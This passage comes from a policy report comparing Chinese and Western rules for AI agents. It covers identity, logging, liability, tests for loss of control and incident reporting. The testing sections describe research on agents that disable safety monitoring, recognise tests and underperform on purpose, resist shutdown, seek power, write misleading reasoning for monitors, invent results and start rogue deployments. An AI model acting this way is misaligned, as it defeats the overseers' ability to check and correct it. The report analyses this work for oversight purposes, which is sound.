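In the United States, the phone agent would not need to register with anyone. NIST's CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to help industry agree on standards, not to issue identities. The initiative supports industry-led standards, American participation in international standards bodies, open protocols that developers maintain together, and research on agents' security and identity. It followed CAISI's request for information on securing agents, which, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), was open until 9 March.

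NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence does more practical work on identity, building demonstrations with technology companies to show how existing standards and products fit together. Its concept paper on software and AI agent identity and authorisation, also from February 2026, was open for comment until 2 April. In it, the center asks how an organisation should identify an agent, how the agent can prove that it acts for a particular person, and how to limit its access when nobody can predict all its actions. The center also asks how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof record, and how to tie each action back to a human authorisation. The paper proposes a project and sets no rules. It concentrates on agents inside organisations, where one employer controls the accounts and the logs, which is an easier case than a booking between a stranger's phone and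 a travel company.

One existing standard the center considers is OAuth, which lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing the password. Google Cloud's *使用三方模式 OAuth 和身份验证管理器进行身份验证* explains how this works for agents. The user grants permission on the outside service's consent page. Google stores the resulting token, a kind of digital pass, in a secure vault, and the agent attaches the token to its requests.

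If the travel company supported this, the traveller would approve access once and the phone agent would present the token when it booked. The company could see whose account the agent was using and which application held the token. This connects the agent to a person more directly than an identity code does. But the token typically covers a class of actions, such as managing bookings, and doesn't prove that the traveller wanted this train. A 2020 extension to OAuth can name the user and the software acting for them in one token, and can list a chain of intermediaries, but only if the companies along the chain choose to use it.

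### Logging duties and their dates

The EU AI Act is more specific about records than about identity. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Providers and the organisations using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Providers must also give a competent authority access to their logs if it makes a reasoned request.

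The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must show the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have considerable freedom to decide which events to log.

These duties start on the same postponed dates as the Act's rules on human oversight, 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Ordinary ticket sales are not on the list, so Article 12 wouldn't cover this booking even then. The EU's data protection law already applies to the records because they concern an identifiable traveller. It lets the traveller ask the company for a copy of their personal data and forbids the company to keep it longer than necessary.

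In its explanation of GB/Z 185, MIIT promises traceability but doesn't list which events to log, set a storage period or give rules on inspection. Older Chinese laws partly fill these gaps. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep relevant network logs for at least six months and to assist the police and state security agencies. The E-Commerce Law requires online platforms to keep transaction information for at least three years. A platform might therefore still have the receipt for the Shanghai ticket long after deleting the agents' conversation.

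| Text | What to record | How long | Who may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Events relevant to risks, substantial changes and monitoring | At least six months | Competent authorities, on a reasoned request |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operation and security incidents | At least six months | Police and state security agencies can demand assistance |
| China's E-Commerce Law | Goods, services and transactions on a platform | At least three years after the transaction | Authorities with a legal right to request the data |
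| NIST's catalogue of security controls | Type, time, place, source and outcome of an event, and the identities involved | The organisation decides | The organisation decides |

NIST's list is the clearest of the four for an engineer, but it binds federal agencies, not the travel company. Western industry advice is looser. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says organisations deploying agents should keep audit logs "where appropriate". The joint guide from several countries' cyber agencies is firmer and treats logging and auditability as baseline requirements, according to Shadow AI Watch.

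Chinese companies and industry groups also go further than the laws. Zhu Dianjun, a Tencent vice-president, told Cui that the company puts agents in the same account and permission system as its other users and records the agents' data access, tool calls and tasks. Under the June guide to personal assistants, financial services should trace every transaction from end to end, Xinhua reports. A company could reasonably do the same for any agent that spends money, whether or not the law requires it in that company's sector.

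### Where responsibility for the ticket could get lost

Suppose the traveller discovers the 10 p.m. booking on Thursday evening and wants a refund. The phone maker says its agent passed on the request correctly, and the travel company says its agent sold what the phone agent ordered.

The Chinese scheme should establish which two agents were involved, but not necessarily what the traveller said. The instruction is in the phone agent's records. The phone maker may hold these records, or they may exist only on the handset. Under the American arrangement, the token shows that the traveller allowed the agent to make bookings, but that doesn't settle the argument about the time. A European regulator would have little to request under the AI Act, because the booking is outside the high-risk list.

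A signed order would help in all three places. Before paying, the phone agent could show the traveller the train, price and refund terms, and attach the traveller's approval to the order in a form that neither company can alter. Following the approval rules from the previous section would then also produce evidence of what the traveller approved. If the traveller approved an order for 10 p.m., the travel company has a strong defence. If the agent approved its own order, the missing signature would show that.

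The chain can also break further along. The travel company's agent may pass the order to a reseller's agent, which treats the travel company as its customer and has no record of the traveller. If the reseller's agent then buys the wrong ticket, an investigator has to match entries in three logs with different clocks and booking numbers. This would be much easier if each agent passed a common transaction number to the next. Automatic rerouting adds another difficulty. *Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration Infrastructure Architecture* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a draft from engineers at Chinese telecoms and network companies, describes a network that can send a request to any authorised agent with the right ability and switch to another if the first fails. The log would need to record which agent finally answered.

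An agent can change while its identity stays the same. If the travel company replaces the model behind its agent on Wednesday night, the agent may keep the same code and credentials but start interpreting "morning" differently. GB/Z 185 provides for updates to an agent's registration, but the activity log also needs to include the model version, the developer's instructions and the list of tools at the time. Without these details, the company may investigate Tuesday's mistake by testing Thursday's agent and wrongly conclude that the mistake was impossible.

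Stolen credentials cause the opposite problem, since the record then clearly identifies an innocent party. Even a perfect record doesn't establish who is liable. Lai and Huang report that Zhao Zhiguo considers responsibility for contracts and transactions that agents make on their own an unsolved problem. According to Li Xinling, Yu Rui, the Ministry of Public Security researcher, wants a digital identity system that lets others recognise, verify and trace an agent. Such a system would identify the parties for a court, which would still have to divide the blame among them.

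### Central registration, surveillance and open protocols

Central registration makes it easier to trace who is behind an agent that does harm. If an unknown agent floods the travel company with false bookings, the company can report the agent's code, and the authorities can ask the registration provider who is behind it. Without a register, the company may have only the internet address of a rented server, and the customer who rented it may have used a false name.

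The same link also lets the authorities start from a person and trace everything their agent has done. The Chinese architecture includes discovery and message-routing services, and whoever runs them could learn which agents contact which others. This would reveal little new when an agent buys a train ticket, because Chinese railways already sell tickets under passengers' real names. It would reveal much more if the agent contacted divorce lawyers or psychiatrists, even without the contents of the messages. A register that covers most personal agents would also be very attractive to hackers.

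Agent identifiers can be designed to protect some privacy. A person's agent could show a different identifier to each company, so that a travel company and a psychiatrist couldn't use the identifiers to link their records. A registration provider would keep the link to the real owner and disclose it only under a court order. OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard, already supports separate identifiers for separate websites. A single permanent code is simpler to trace but lacks this protection. Li and colleagues propose that only authorised parties should see records of agents' interactions, which is a good rule if somebody independent decides who is authorised.

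Open protocols avoid the single register but leave more to choice. For example, the 2025 versions of the Model Context Protocol made authorisation optional, so two products could comply even if only one checked who was calling. Voluntary schemes also tend to attract companies that are already careful. The operator of a fraudulent booking agent has no reason to join one, and travellers will be exposed unless reputable services refuse to deal with unidentified agents.

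The choice between the two approaches doesn't follow national borders. *AWiki* (Chang Gaowei, 2026) proposes a federated system in which users hold their own cryptographic identities and messages between agents are encrypted end to end. This protects the traveller's privacy, but the companies that carry the messages can't read them, so an investigator would need the records of one of the two agents. A cryptographic identity also shows only that the same key holder has returned, not the holder's legal name.

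Chinese platforms offer a middle option by registering agents themselves. Alibaba Cloud's *Register your first agent* requires at least one registrant to pass an identity check, and asks for a server certificate and a domain name that the customer controls. Alipay (2026) describes a hub that registers and authenticates agents, issues certificates and connects agents to services including travel. Such a platform can trace a bad booking without a national register, but it also collects a lot of information about its customers, and its records may not extend beyond its own network.

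A sensible compromise would match the strength of the identity check to the action. An agent would need a verified owner to spend money or sign a contract, but not to look up a timetable. Most everyday searches would then stay out of the register, and the travel company could still pursue someone over an unpaid ticket. GB/Z 185, as MIIT describes it, requires mutual authentication before any interaction, which is stricter than necessary for a timetable request.

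### Why the agent chose the wrong train

Even if every log in the example is complete, the investigator can see that the phone agent received "Friday morning", found two trains, and ordered the one at 10 p.m., but not why it chose that train. The model could have produced the same order by putting the price limit above the time, misreading the timetable, or following a hidden instruction on the travel company's page.

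Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can store that text. It is useful evidence but can be incomplete or misleading. In a 2025 experiment, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows why an investigator can't assume that written reasoning fully and accurately explains what a model did. Newer models may also be better at writing reasoning that satisfies a monitor.

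This limits what NIST's cybersecurity center can learn from a log of "intent". A log can preserve the user's instruction and the agent's stated plan, and tamper-proofing can guarantee that nobody changed them later, but not that the plan caused the action. Network records reveal even less about why an agent acted, and Li and colleagues deliberately exclude the agents' internal workings from theirs.

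Investigators can learn more by rerunning the case with the same model, instructions and pages, then removing one element at a time. If the agent picks the morning train whenever they delete a certain line from the travel company's page, that line probably caused the error. They need the exact model version and everything the model read, and they need many runs because a model can give different answers to the same input. To make this possible, a company has to store much more than a list of actions, including any private messages the agent read. Keeping such records for every user for six months would be a serious privacy risk, so it makes sense to keep the full records briefly and extend the period only when somebody reports a problem.

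## Tests for loss of control in Chinese and Western institutions

Tests should find an agent's faults early, ideally before release, while records help a company investigate after something has gone wrong. China has a national standard for generative AI that sets numerical pass marks for what a model writes. As of early December 2026, neither China nor any Western government had set a pass mark for what an agent does, although Chinese and Western researchers had built many tests that could be used to set one.

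### Pass marks for what a model writes

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that the standard supplies the technical detail for the CAC's 2023 rules. Those rules require a public AI service that could sway opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator. The standard lists 31 categories of risk, which cover harmful content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices, individual rights and unreliable service.

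According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, a provider keeps at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and testers draw 300 from each list. The model must refuse at least 285 (95%) of the dangerous questions and may refuse no more than 15 of the legitimate ones. The limit on false refusals stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything.

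An inspector can easily repeat such a test with another 300 questions. Providers do the first round themselves. An earlier TC260 document with the same English title, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, required them to assess their own service and submit a report when they filed the service.

The method doesn't transfer easily to agents. GB/T 45654 covers how a mailbox agent answers someone who asks how to forge an invoice, but it doesn't cover whether the agent permanently deletes real invoices. A 95% pass mark would also be far too low for some actions. An agent that handles 300 requests a day and exceeds its authority in 5% of them does so 15 times a day, which might be tolerable if it misfiles newsletters but not if it makes bank transfers.

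Stricter limits on failure rates require many more trials. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a clean run of 300 only rules out failure rates above roughly 1%. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 30,000 clean trials. That is feasible in a simulation, but hardly in a test where a person has to check each result. A flat ban on payments, like the one in T/SIA 065, avoids much of this work because an inspector mainly has to check that the agent has no way to pay.

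### Chinese proposals for testing agents

TC260's research report on agents proposes a standard for security testing. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecoms agency (ITU), mentions an MIIT committee's project on general security requirements. The planned mandatory standard on agent applications would be the obvious place to set pass marks, since its drafters want requirements that a laboratory can test.

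China Mobile, which leads that drafting, has already published a detailed proposal of its own. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, define 55 metrics in four groups:

| Group | Metrics | Example of what testers check |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 10 | Whether it remembers its safety rules in a very long text |
| Interaction | 14 | Whether it hands over to a person before a large transfer |
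| Operation | 9 | Whether any process keeps running after a shutdown command |
| Basic security | 22 | Whether one user can read another user's stored memory |

The tests in the operation group are the most relevant to loss of control. In one, testers let an agent revise its own instructions and code 100 times, then check whether it has disabled its safety monitoring. In others, they check whether agents collude, or whether an agent drifts from its goal during a long task. Much of the rest covers ordinary security and compliance, such as whether the company keeps its logs for six months.

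Each metric is the share of test cases that the agent passes, and the testers average the metrics into a score out of 100. An agent that scores 80 or more is low-risk. One that scores from 60 up to 80 needs repairs and a manual review before deployment, and one that scores below 60 must go offline immediately. These consequences are much clearer than those of most tests, but nobody has to apply them. The proposal is an individual working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it expires on 6 January 2027.

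An average score is a poor measure of whether an agent can be stopped, because with equal weights, an agent that fails every shutdown test and passes everything else scores about 97. Han and colleagues exclude agents with serious defects from the low-risk and medium-risk grades but define the high-risk grade as a score below 60, so it is unclear which grade this agent would receive. Testers may also adjust the weights to suit the product, so two laboratories could give the same agent different scores.

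The first results were bad for both agents tested. In slides also titled *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, Meiling Chen of China Mobile reports 9.09 points for a February version of OpenClaw and 57.06 for Hermes, another agent program. The decimals are unreliable because the weights on the slide add up to 102%. A case also counts as a failure if the agent doesn't respond in time, so the scores alone don't show how often either agent did something dangerous.

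CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, offers certificates for products. Companies register their products, and CAICT tests them in June and July and then publishes the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In February 2026 it added loss of control, deception, model self-awareness and agents to its safety benchmark. It has also built a Trusted Agent Testbed, which ITU says supports tests of protocols, benchmark performance, collaboration and security. The testbed's stated aims include lower testing costs and better coordination, so it seems meant to help agents work together at least as much as to keep them under control.

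CAICT has so far published results for much less than its benchmark is meant to cover. Its results for the first quarter of 2026 covered agents on phones and other devices. AI Safety in China reports that these agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. An agent can therefore avoid producing the kind of harmful content that GB/T 45654 covers and still carry out a harmful instruction. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and it was unclear when CAICT would test for loss of control.

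CAICT's earlier benchmark included topics such as "Appeal for power", but its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In July 2025, a separate CAICT test of 15 coding models rated nine as medium-risk and two as high-risk. CAICT named the three developers but mostly withheld which result belonged to which model. This protects the companies but prevents customers from identifying and avoiding the two high-risk models.

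### What a model is able to do

Western evaluators have put much of their effort into measuring ability. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from late 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, according to *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*. A few months later, the best models that companies shared with METR had reached 16 to 20 hours, the most its test could measure, according to the news site Forkast.

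The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found the same trend from a lower starting point. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, compared with less than 5% in late 2023. In cybersecurity, they progressed from completing apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to completing tasks that normally require ten years' experience in 2025. Newer models have since exceeded these figures, so they are more useful for showing how quickly models improved than for describing current agents.

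An ability test can show that an agent is too weak to do much damage if it misbehaves, but not that it will misbehave. For several years, developers relied on this "inability argument" in their system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. METR used it for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon was well below what it would need to run AI research alone or survive as a rogue copy. The argument is simple and fairly convincing for a weak model, but it weakens with every release as models become more capable. Testers may also underestimate a model because they fail to bring out everything it can do.

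Once a model is clearly capable of sabotage, its developer has to argue that safeguards would stop it or that it wouldn't try. The system card or risk report therefore needs evidence about the model's behaviour and the company's monitoring, because high scores on software tasks don't show that the model is safe. Anthropic, for example, published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026.

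METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined ability and monitoring together. It considered whether those agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developer's permission, and found that they plausibly could start a small one. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that disabling or fooling the companies' monitors would have been very hard for the models of that time. Forkast also mentions weaknesses, including poor judgement on tasks that needed strategy and stealth.

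Chinese researchers also test for dangerous abilities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. It is based on a framework the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, under which models that cross "yellow lines" need more protection and those that cross "red lines" can face limits on development or release. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and cyber offence, without publishing the results.

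### What a model tends to do

The most ambitious Chinese attempt to combine ability with behaviour appeared in November 2026. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, borrow an idea from criminology, that harmful conduct requires a motive, the ability to act and weak supervision. The team is mostly from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, with one member at Cambridge. They tested 13 models, ten of them Chinese, on 29 tasks that measure 13 aspects of behaviour:

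- **Motive:** exploring beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).
- **Ability:** autonomy, cyber capability, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- **Evasion of monitoring:** awareness of the situation, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion and sabotage.

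Each model's score is the product of three factors (motive, ability and evasion), and each factor is the average of its aspects. A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for ability and 0.5 for evasion would score 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12. Because the factors are multiplied, a very capable model with almost no harmful motive gets a low score, as does a model with a harmful motive but no ability to act on it. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

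Huang and colleagues then tested whether the score predicts failures. They wrote 20 scenarios with 20 variations each, 400 cases in all, in which an agent could, for example, shut down a competing program to free memory for itself. A case counted as a failure only if the agent did the harmful thing and a monitoring model, GPT-4.1, missed it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, but it fell to 0.57 when they compared individual scenarios. The score therefore accounts for about 70% of the variance between models but only about a third of the variance between particular model-and-scenario pairs. This makes it more useful for ranking models than for predicting whether, say, a hospital's agent will fail at a particular job.

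The ranking was not simply a ranking by ability. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities, but Gemini failed more often. Longer reasoning made things worse in one respect, since versions of Alibaba's Qwen that reason before answering scored 18% to 33% higher on harmful motives than versions that don't. (The earlier study from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile also found that better reasoning didn't reduce misbehaviour.)

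The 400 cases are less natural than they sound. Some of the published examples push the agent hard toward the bad outcome, and in one the operator instructs it to keep an unauthorised copy of a dangerous file. An agent that obeys has done something harmful, but it has hardly escaped the operator's control. The 0.84 correlation is between two sets of artificial tests and covers only 13 models, of which the three American ones are several generations old.

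The framework is still useful to developers because it shows them what to fix. The researchers retrained one Qwen model only on the motives where it scored badly. Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25% with almost no loss of general performance, and to 22% when they also told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect. Retraining on all five motives reduced failures by the same amount but lowered general performance more.

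*Boiling the Frog*, by Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), comes closest to a Western counterpart, and it links its scenarios to the risk categories in the EU code of practice. Each of its 157 chains of requests starts with a simulated office worker asking for harmless edits to files, and most later include a request for a dangerous change. The researchers inspect the resulting files and ignore what the agent says. Across nine models, 44.4% of the risky cases ended with a file in an unsafe state. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, at 92.9%. In the scenarios on loss of control, the overall rate was 93.3%, and no model's rate was below 70%.

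That last result is alarming, but the agent makes the dangerous change because a user asks for it. The result shows that agents do a poor job of protecting human oversight when an employee wants to weaken it. It doesn't measure how often an agent would weaken oversight on its own initiative. METR's study contains evidence closer to that question. Forkast reports that at least 16% of successful runs on the study's hardest tasks involved cheating, including invented results and attempts to get around security measures.

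The tests also score idle agents in opposite ways. An agent that never responds would score zero out of 100 on China Mobile's benchmark, because every timeout counts as a failure. In *Boiling the Frog* it would have a perfect record, because it would never change a file. Bisconti and colleagues recognise this problem and also measure ordinary competence. When they ran GPT-5.3 through one agent program, its unsafe changes fell to 3.8%, but it also did less of the harmless work. A regulator who wanted a single pass mark would first have to decide whether to count an agent that does nothing as safe.

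Concordia AI's monitoring platform tracks leading Chinese and foreign models over time, scoring their abilities and safety in cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest loss-of-control index seen so far rose 50% over the year covered by the platform's first report, more than in any other area. The index stayed low throughout for GPT and Claude models but rose sharply for xAI's Grok.

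In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety was stagnating. One likely reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse a list of dangerous requests, and GB/T 45654 sets a numerical target for Chinese providers. No comparable list exists for deception or resisting shutdown. Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July, and in August Concordia AI said that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. The new version could account for some of that increase, so the increase is safer to treat as a warning about those models than as a measure of how fast the danger is growing.

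### Simulated offices and real systems

Most of these tests run in a simulation. The agents in *Boiling the Frog* have no network connection and only three tools, which list, read and write files. This makes the results easy to check and prevents accidents, but a real office agent also has a browser, a mail account and perhaps the company's bank login. A model that passes with three tools could fail with thirty because it would have more ways to go wrong.

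*RAS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark from Zhejiang University, has 80 ordinary test cases and 3,802 attacks, and supports both simulated and real tools. In tests on six models, the attacks reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by an average of 36.78%, and succeeded 85.65% of the time in academic settings. These results measure resistance to outsiders, which matters for loss of control because a hijacked agent is no longer under its owner's control. They provide little evidence about whether an agent would exceed its authority unprompted.

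Researchers at Fudan University have tried a compromise called AutoControl Arena, described in AI Safety in China. Files, databases and tools run as real code, while a language model writes the conversations and other details around them. This prevents files from disappearing without cause, as sometimes happens when a model invents the whole environment. In these tests, weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate work. An evaluator who counted only harmful outcomes would miss this difference, which is important for choosing a remedy. The weaker agents need better training or simpler tasks, while the stronger ones need a monitor that checks their explanations.

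Testing agents on real systems gives the best evidence but carries the highest risk. In 2026, agents under test at several laboratories reached other organisations' computers. China Mobile's draft requires testers to isolate the test environment physically from working systems and excludes live internet data that they can't reproduce. These precautions are prudent, but they also remove much of the disorder an agent will face in real use. METR avoided some of this trade-off by studying agents that AI companies were already using for real work, with the companies' own monitoring in place. Most other evaluators would need similar access to do the same.

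### When the model recognises the test

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a summary of the scientific review of the same name, lists among the review's main findings that models are learning to tell safety tests from real use. A model that recognizes a test may behave more safely than usual, so the results may reveal little about how it behaves in real use.

If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate can be far below its true rate. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 10% of the real situations where it has the chance, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will see a failure rate of 0.2 × 10% = 2%. In 300 cases, they should expect about 6 failures instead of the 30 that the true rate implies. Running 3,000 cases would only measure the 2% more precisely, and wouldn't distinguish this agent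 from one that really does fail 2% of the time.

Both kinds of test are less reliable when a model can tell it is being tested. The model can hide a dangerous skill in an ability test by doing badly on purpose, but faking a behaviour test is easier because it only has to behave well, which leaves no suspicious gap in its results. GB/T 45654 has the same weakness, since a list of 300 dangerous questions looks very much like an exam. The harm is smaller for this standard because a model that refuses to explain bomb-making in an exam will generally refuse a customer who asks in the same words.

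Huang and colleagues provide some of the best data on this. The models they tested averaged 0.71 for situational awareness, but only 0.18 for deliberate underperformance and 0.21 for sabotage. Most models could therefore recognise that they were being watched, but far fewer acted on it. This is fairly reassuring about the models tested, but awareness of being watched, one of the two conditions for a misleading test, is already common.

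Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more aware of its situation than most models and took much less action against its monitors than Gemini 3 Pro did. Huang and colleagues suggest that it may have learned in training not to act on what it notices. It may instead have noticed that it was being tested and behaved accordingly. The scores fit both explanations, and only evidence from real use could show which is right.

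Multiplying the three values makes the problem worse. A model whose true values are 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for ability and 0.5 for evasion should score 0.12. If it hides most of its motive during the test and gets 0.1 for that value, its total falls to 0.03, and it looks safer than any of the 13 models in the study. The score counts situational awareness as a risk, which offsets a little of the drop but can't recover the hidden motive.

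Tests may also overstate how often a model fails, because a model that thinks a scenario is fake may do things it would refuse to do to a real person. A model may also carry on in a real system because it believes it is still in a test, as some models did in 2026. Testers therefore can't correct their results by adding a fixed amount to the failure rate.

Evaluators can read the model's written reasoning and set aside the runs in which it mentions a test. This helps, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and METR has published research on how far models can control what appears in their reasoning. More realistic tests also help until models learn to recognise them. The strongest check is to compare test results with a sample of the agent's real work, which a company with good activity records can do with fairly little effort. If the agent exceeds its permissions in 2% of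 tests but 10% of real tasks, the company knows its tests are misleading.

### Who runs the tests and what follows a failure

| Test | Who runs it | Main subject | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654-2025 | The provider, for the regulator | Content | Can hold up the service's filing |
| CAICT's benchmark | A state-backed institute, on products that companies enter | Content, agents and, on paper, loss of control | Mostly anonymous publication |
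| China Mobile's proposal | Not specified | Security and working controls | Offline below 60 points, if anyone adopts it |
| Huang and colleagues | University researchers | Motive, ability and evasion | Nothing automatic |
| Concordia AI's platform | An independent organisation | Ability and safety over time | Nothing automatic |
| UK AISI's trend tests | A government institute | Mainly ability | Nothing automatic |
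| METR's pilot study | An independent evaluator, with the companies' cooperation | Means, motive and opportunity | The company decides |

Huang and colleagues measure both ability and behaviour, so the table doesn't support a simple contrast between Western tests of ability and Chinese tests of behaviour. Their three factors closely resemble METR's means, motive and opportunity, as they point out. The clearer difference is that METR could examine agents at work inside four of the largest American developers, whereas Huang and colleagues, like most outside researchers, tested finished models. Inside access is very valuable, even when the company can withdraw it, because the most dangerous agents may well be those a laboratory uses before anyone outside has heard of them.

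Chinese regulators control AI services offered to the public more tightly than research. A provider must submit an assessment to register a chatbot, but ChinAI cites the legal scholar Zhang Linghan's view that China doesn't require regular adversarial testing of frontier models and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. This may be partly because the subject is a low priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low governance priority, judging it unlikely in the near term.

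In the West, what happens after a bad test result depends mostly on the developer's own safety framework, whose limits are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company less than 25% for defining its risk tolerance, partly because words like "severe" and "acceptable" were not tied to measurable conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line. Even when a good test gives a worrying result, a company therefore has considerable freedom to decide what to do next.

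Zhang and colleagues want China to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers commit in advance to what they will do at each level of danger. They argue that GB/T 45654 shows Chinese regulators are willing to set numerical limits. That is true for content, where a provider that fails a test faces some retraining and a delay. Enforcing a limit that keeps a company's best model off the market would take more resolve, especially when the company can reasonably object that the test measured obedience or that the model detected it was being tested.

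Regulators can already require suppliers of everyday agents to show that a stop command leaves nothing running, that a revoked permission takes effect at once, and that the agent can't approve its own payments, without waiting for researchers to settle how to measure motives. These tests check the controls around the model more than its intentions, so an agent gains much less from recognising that it is being tested. China Mobile's draft includes versions of several of these tests, which would be more useful as separate requirements, each with its own pass mark, than as a few points in an average of 55.

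## Rules for reporting agent incidents

If an agent's stop command leaves a process running and this takes down a hospital's booking system, someone may have only hours to report it to a government. A company that finds the same fault in a test can fix it without telling anyone. China puts the reporting duty mainly on the organisation whose network is affected. The AI laws of the EU, California and New York put it on the developer, who may be in another country and may not know about the incident.

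### TC260's emergency response guide

Chinese planning for AI emergencies covers much more than agents. Zhang and colleagues point out that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 TC260 issued a practice guide for providers of generative AI services on preparing for and responding to such incidents.

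The newsletter AI Safety in China describes three types of incident in the guide: harmful or illegal content, data leaks and tampering, and cyberattacks, which include tampering with a model. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists ten. The longer list comes from GB/T 20986-2023, the national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents, which also has classes for equipment failure, improper operations and abnormal behaviour. Improper operations include the abuse of permissions, which is the closest match for an agent that exceeds its authority, although that class was presumably written with employees in mind.

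A provider then grades the incident by the importance of the service or data, the loss to the business and the harm to society. Level 1 covers the most severe incidents, such as AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. A mass leak of sensitive personal data is Level 2, and Levels 3 and 4 cover lesser incidents. Providers should report incidents at Levels 1 to 3 immediately and those at Level 4 through routine channels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*.

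The response has four phases:

1. **Preparation.** The provider sets up a response team, writes plans for each class and level of incident, and holds drills.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** Software watches the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, as well as network traffic, and raises alerts automatically.
3. **Response.** Staff grade the incident, start the matching plan, investigate, contain the damage and notify regulators. They test the service before bringing it back.
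4. **Review.** The provider audits what happened and updates its plans and training.

The guide closely follows China's existing practice for cybersecurity incidents, and these steps would suit most online services better than they suit agents. Containment can mean suspending the service or retraining the model, which is enough for a chatbot that gives out dangerous advice. But an agent may have left a scheduled job on someone else's server, or may still hold valid credentials for a customer's bank account, so the provider would also need to revoke its credentials and find everything it started.

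The guide doesn't mention loss of control, as AI Safety in China notes, even though TC260 added a principle on preventing it to its governance framework the same month. The guide is also not binding. The deadlines companies have to meet come from the CAC.

### Hours to report in China

The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, including foreign companies. In its Q&A on the measures, the CAC explains that reporting incidents quickly helps stop harm from spreading, and that the United States, the EU, Australia and India already impose similar duties.

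Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, have one hour to tell their sector's regulator and the police. Central government bodies have two hours to tell their own department's cyberspace office. Everyone else has four hours to tell the provincial branch of the CAC, which must pass the most serious cases to the national office within another hour. The national office could therefore know about a major failure at an ordinary company within five hours.

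It is less clear when the reporting period starts. Huld's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* counts from when the incident occurs, while Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* considers it more likely that the period starts when the operator becomes aware of the incident. The difference is very important for agents, because a company may take days to notice that an agent with a valid password has been doing the wrong thing.

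The measures have four grades of severity, and only the top three require a report. An incident reaches the lowest reportable grade, "relatively serious", if it meets any one of several thresholds:

- direct losses of more than 5 million yuan
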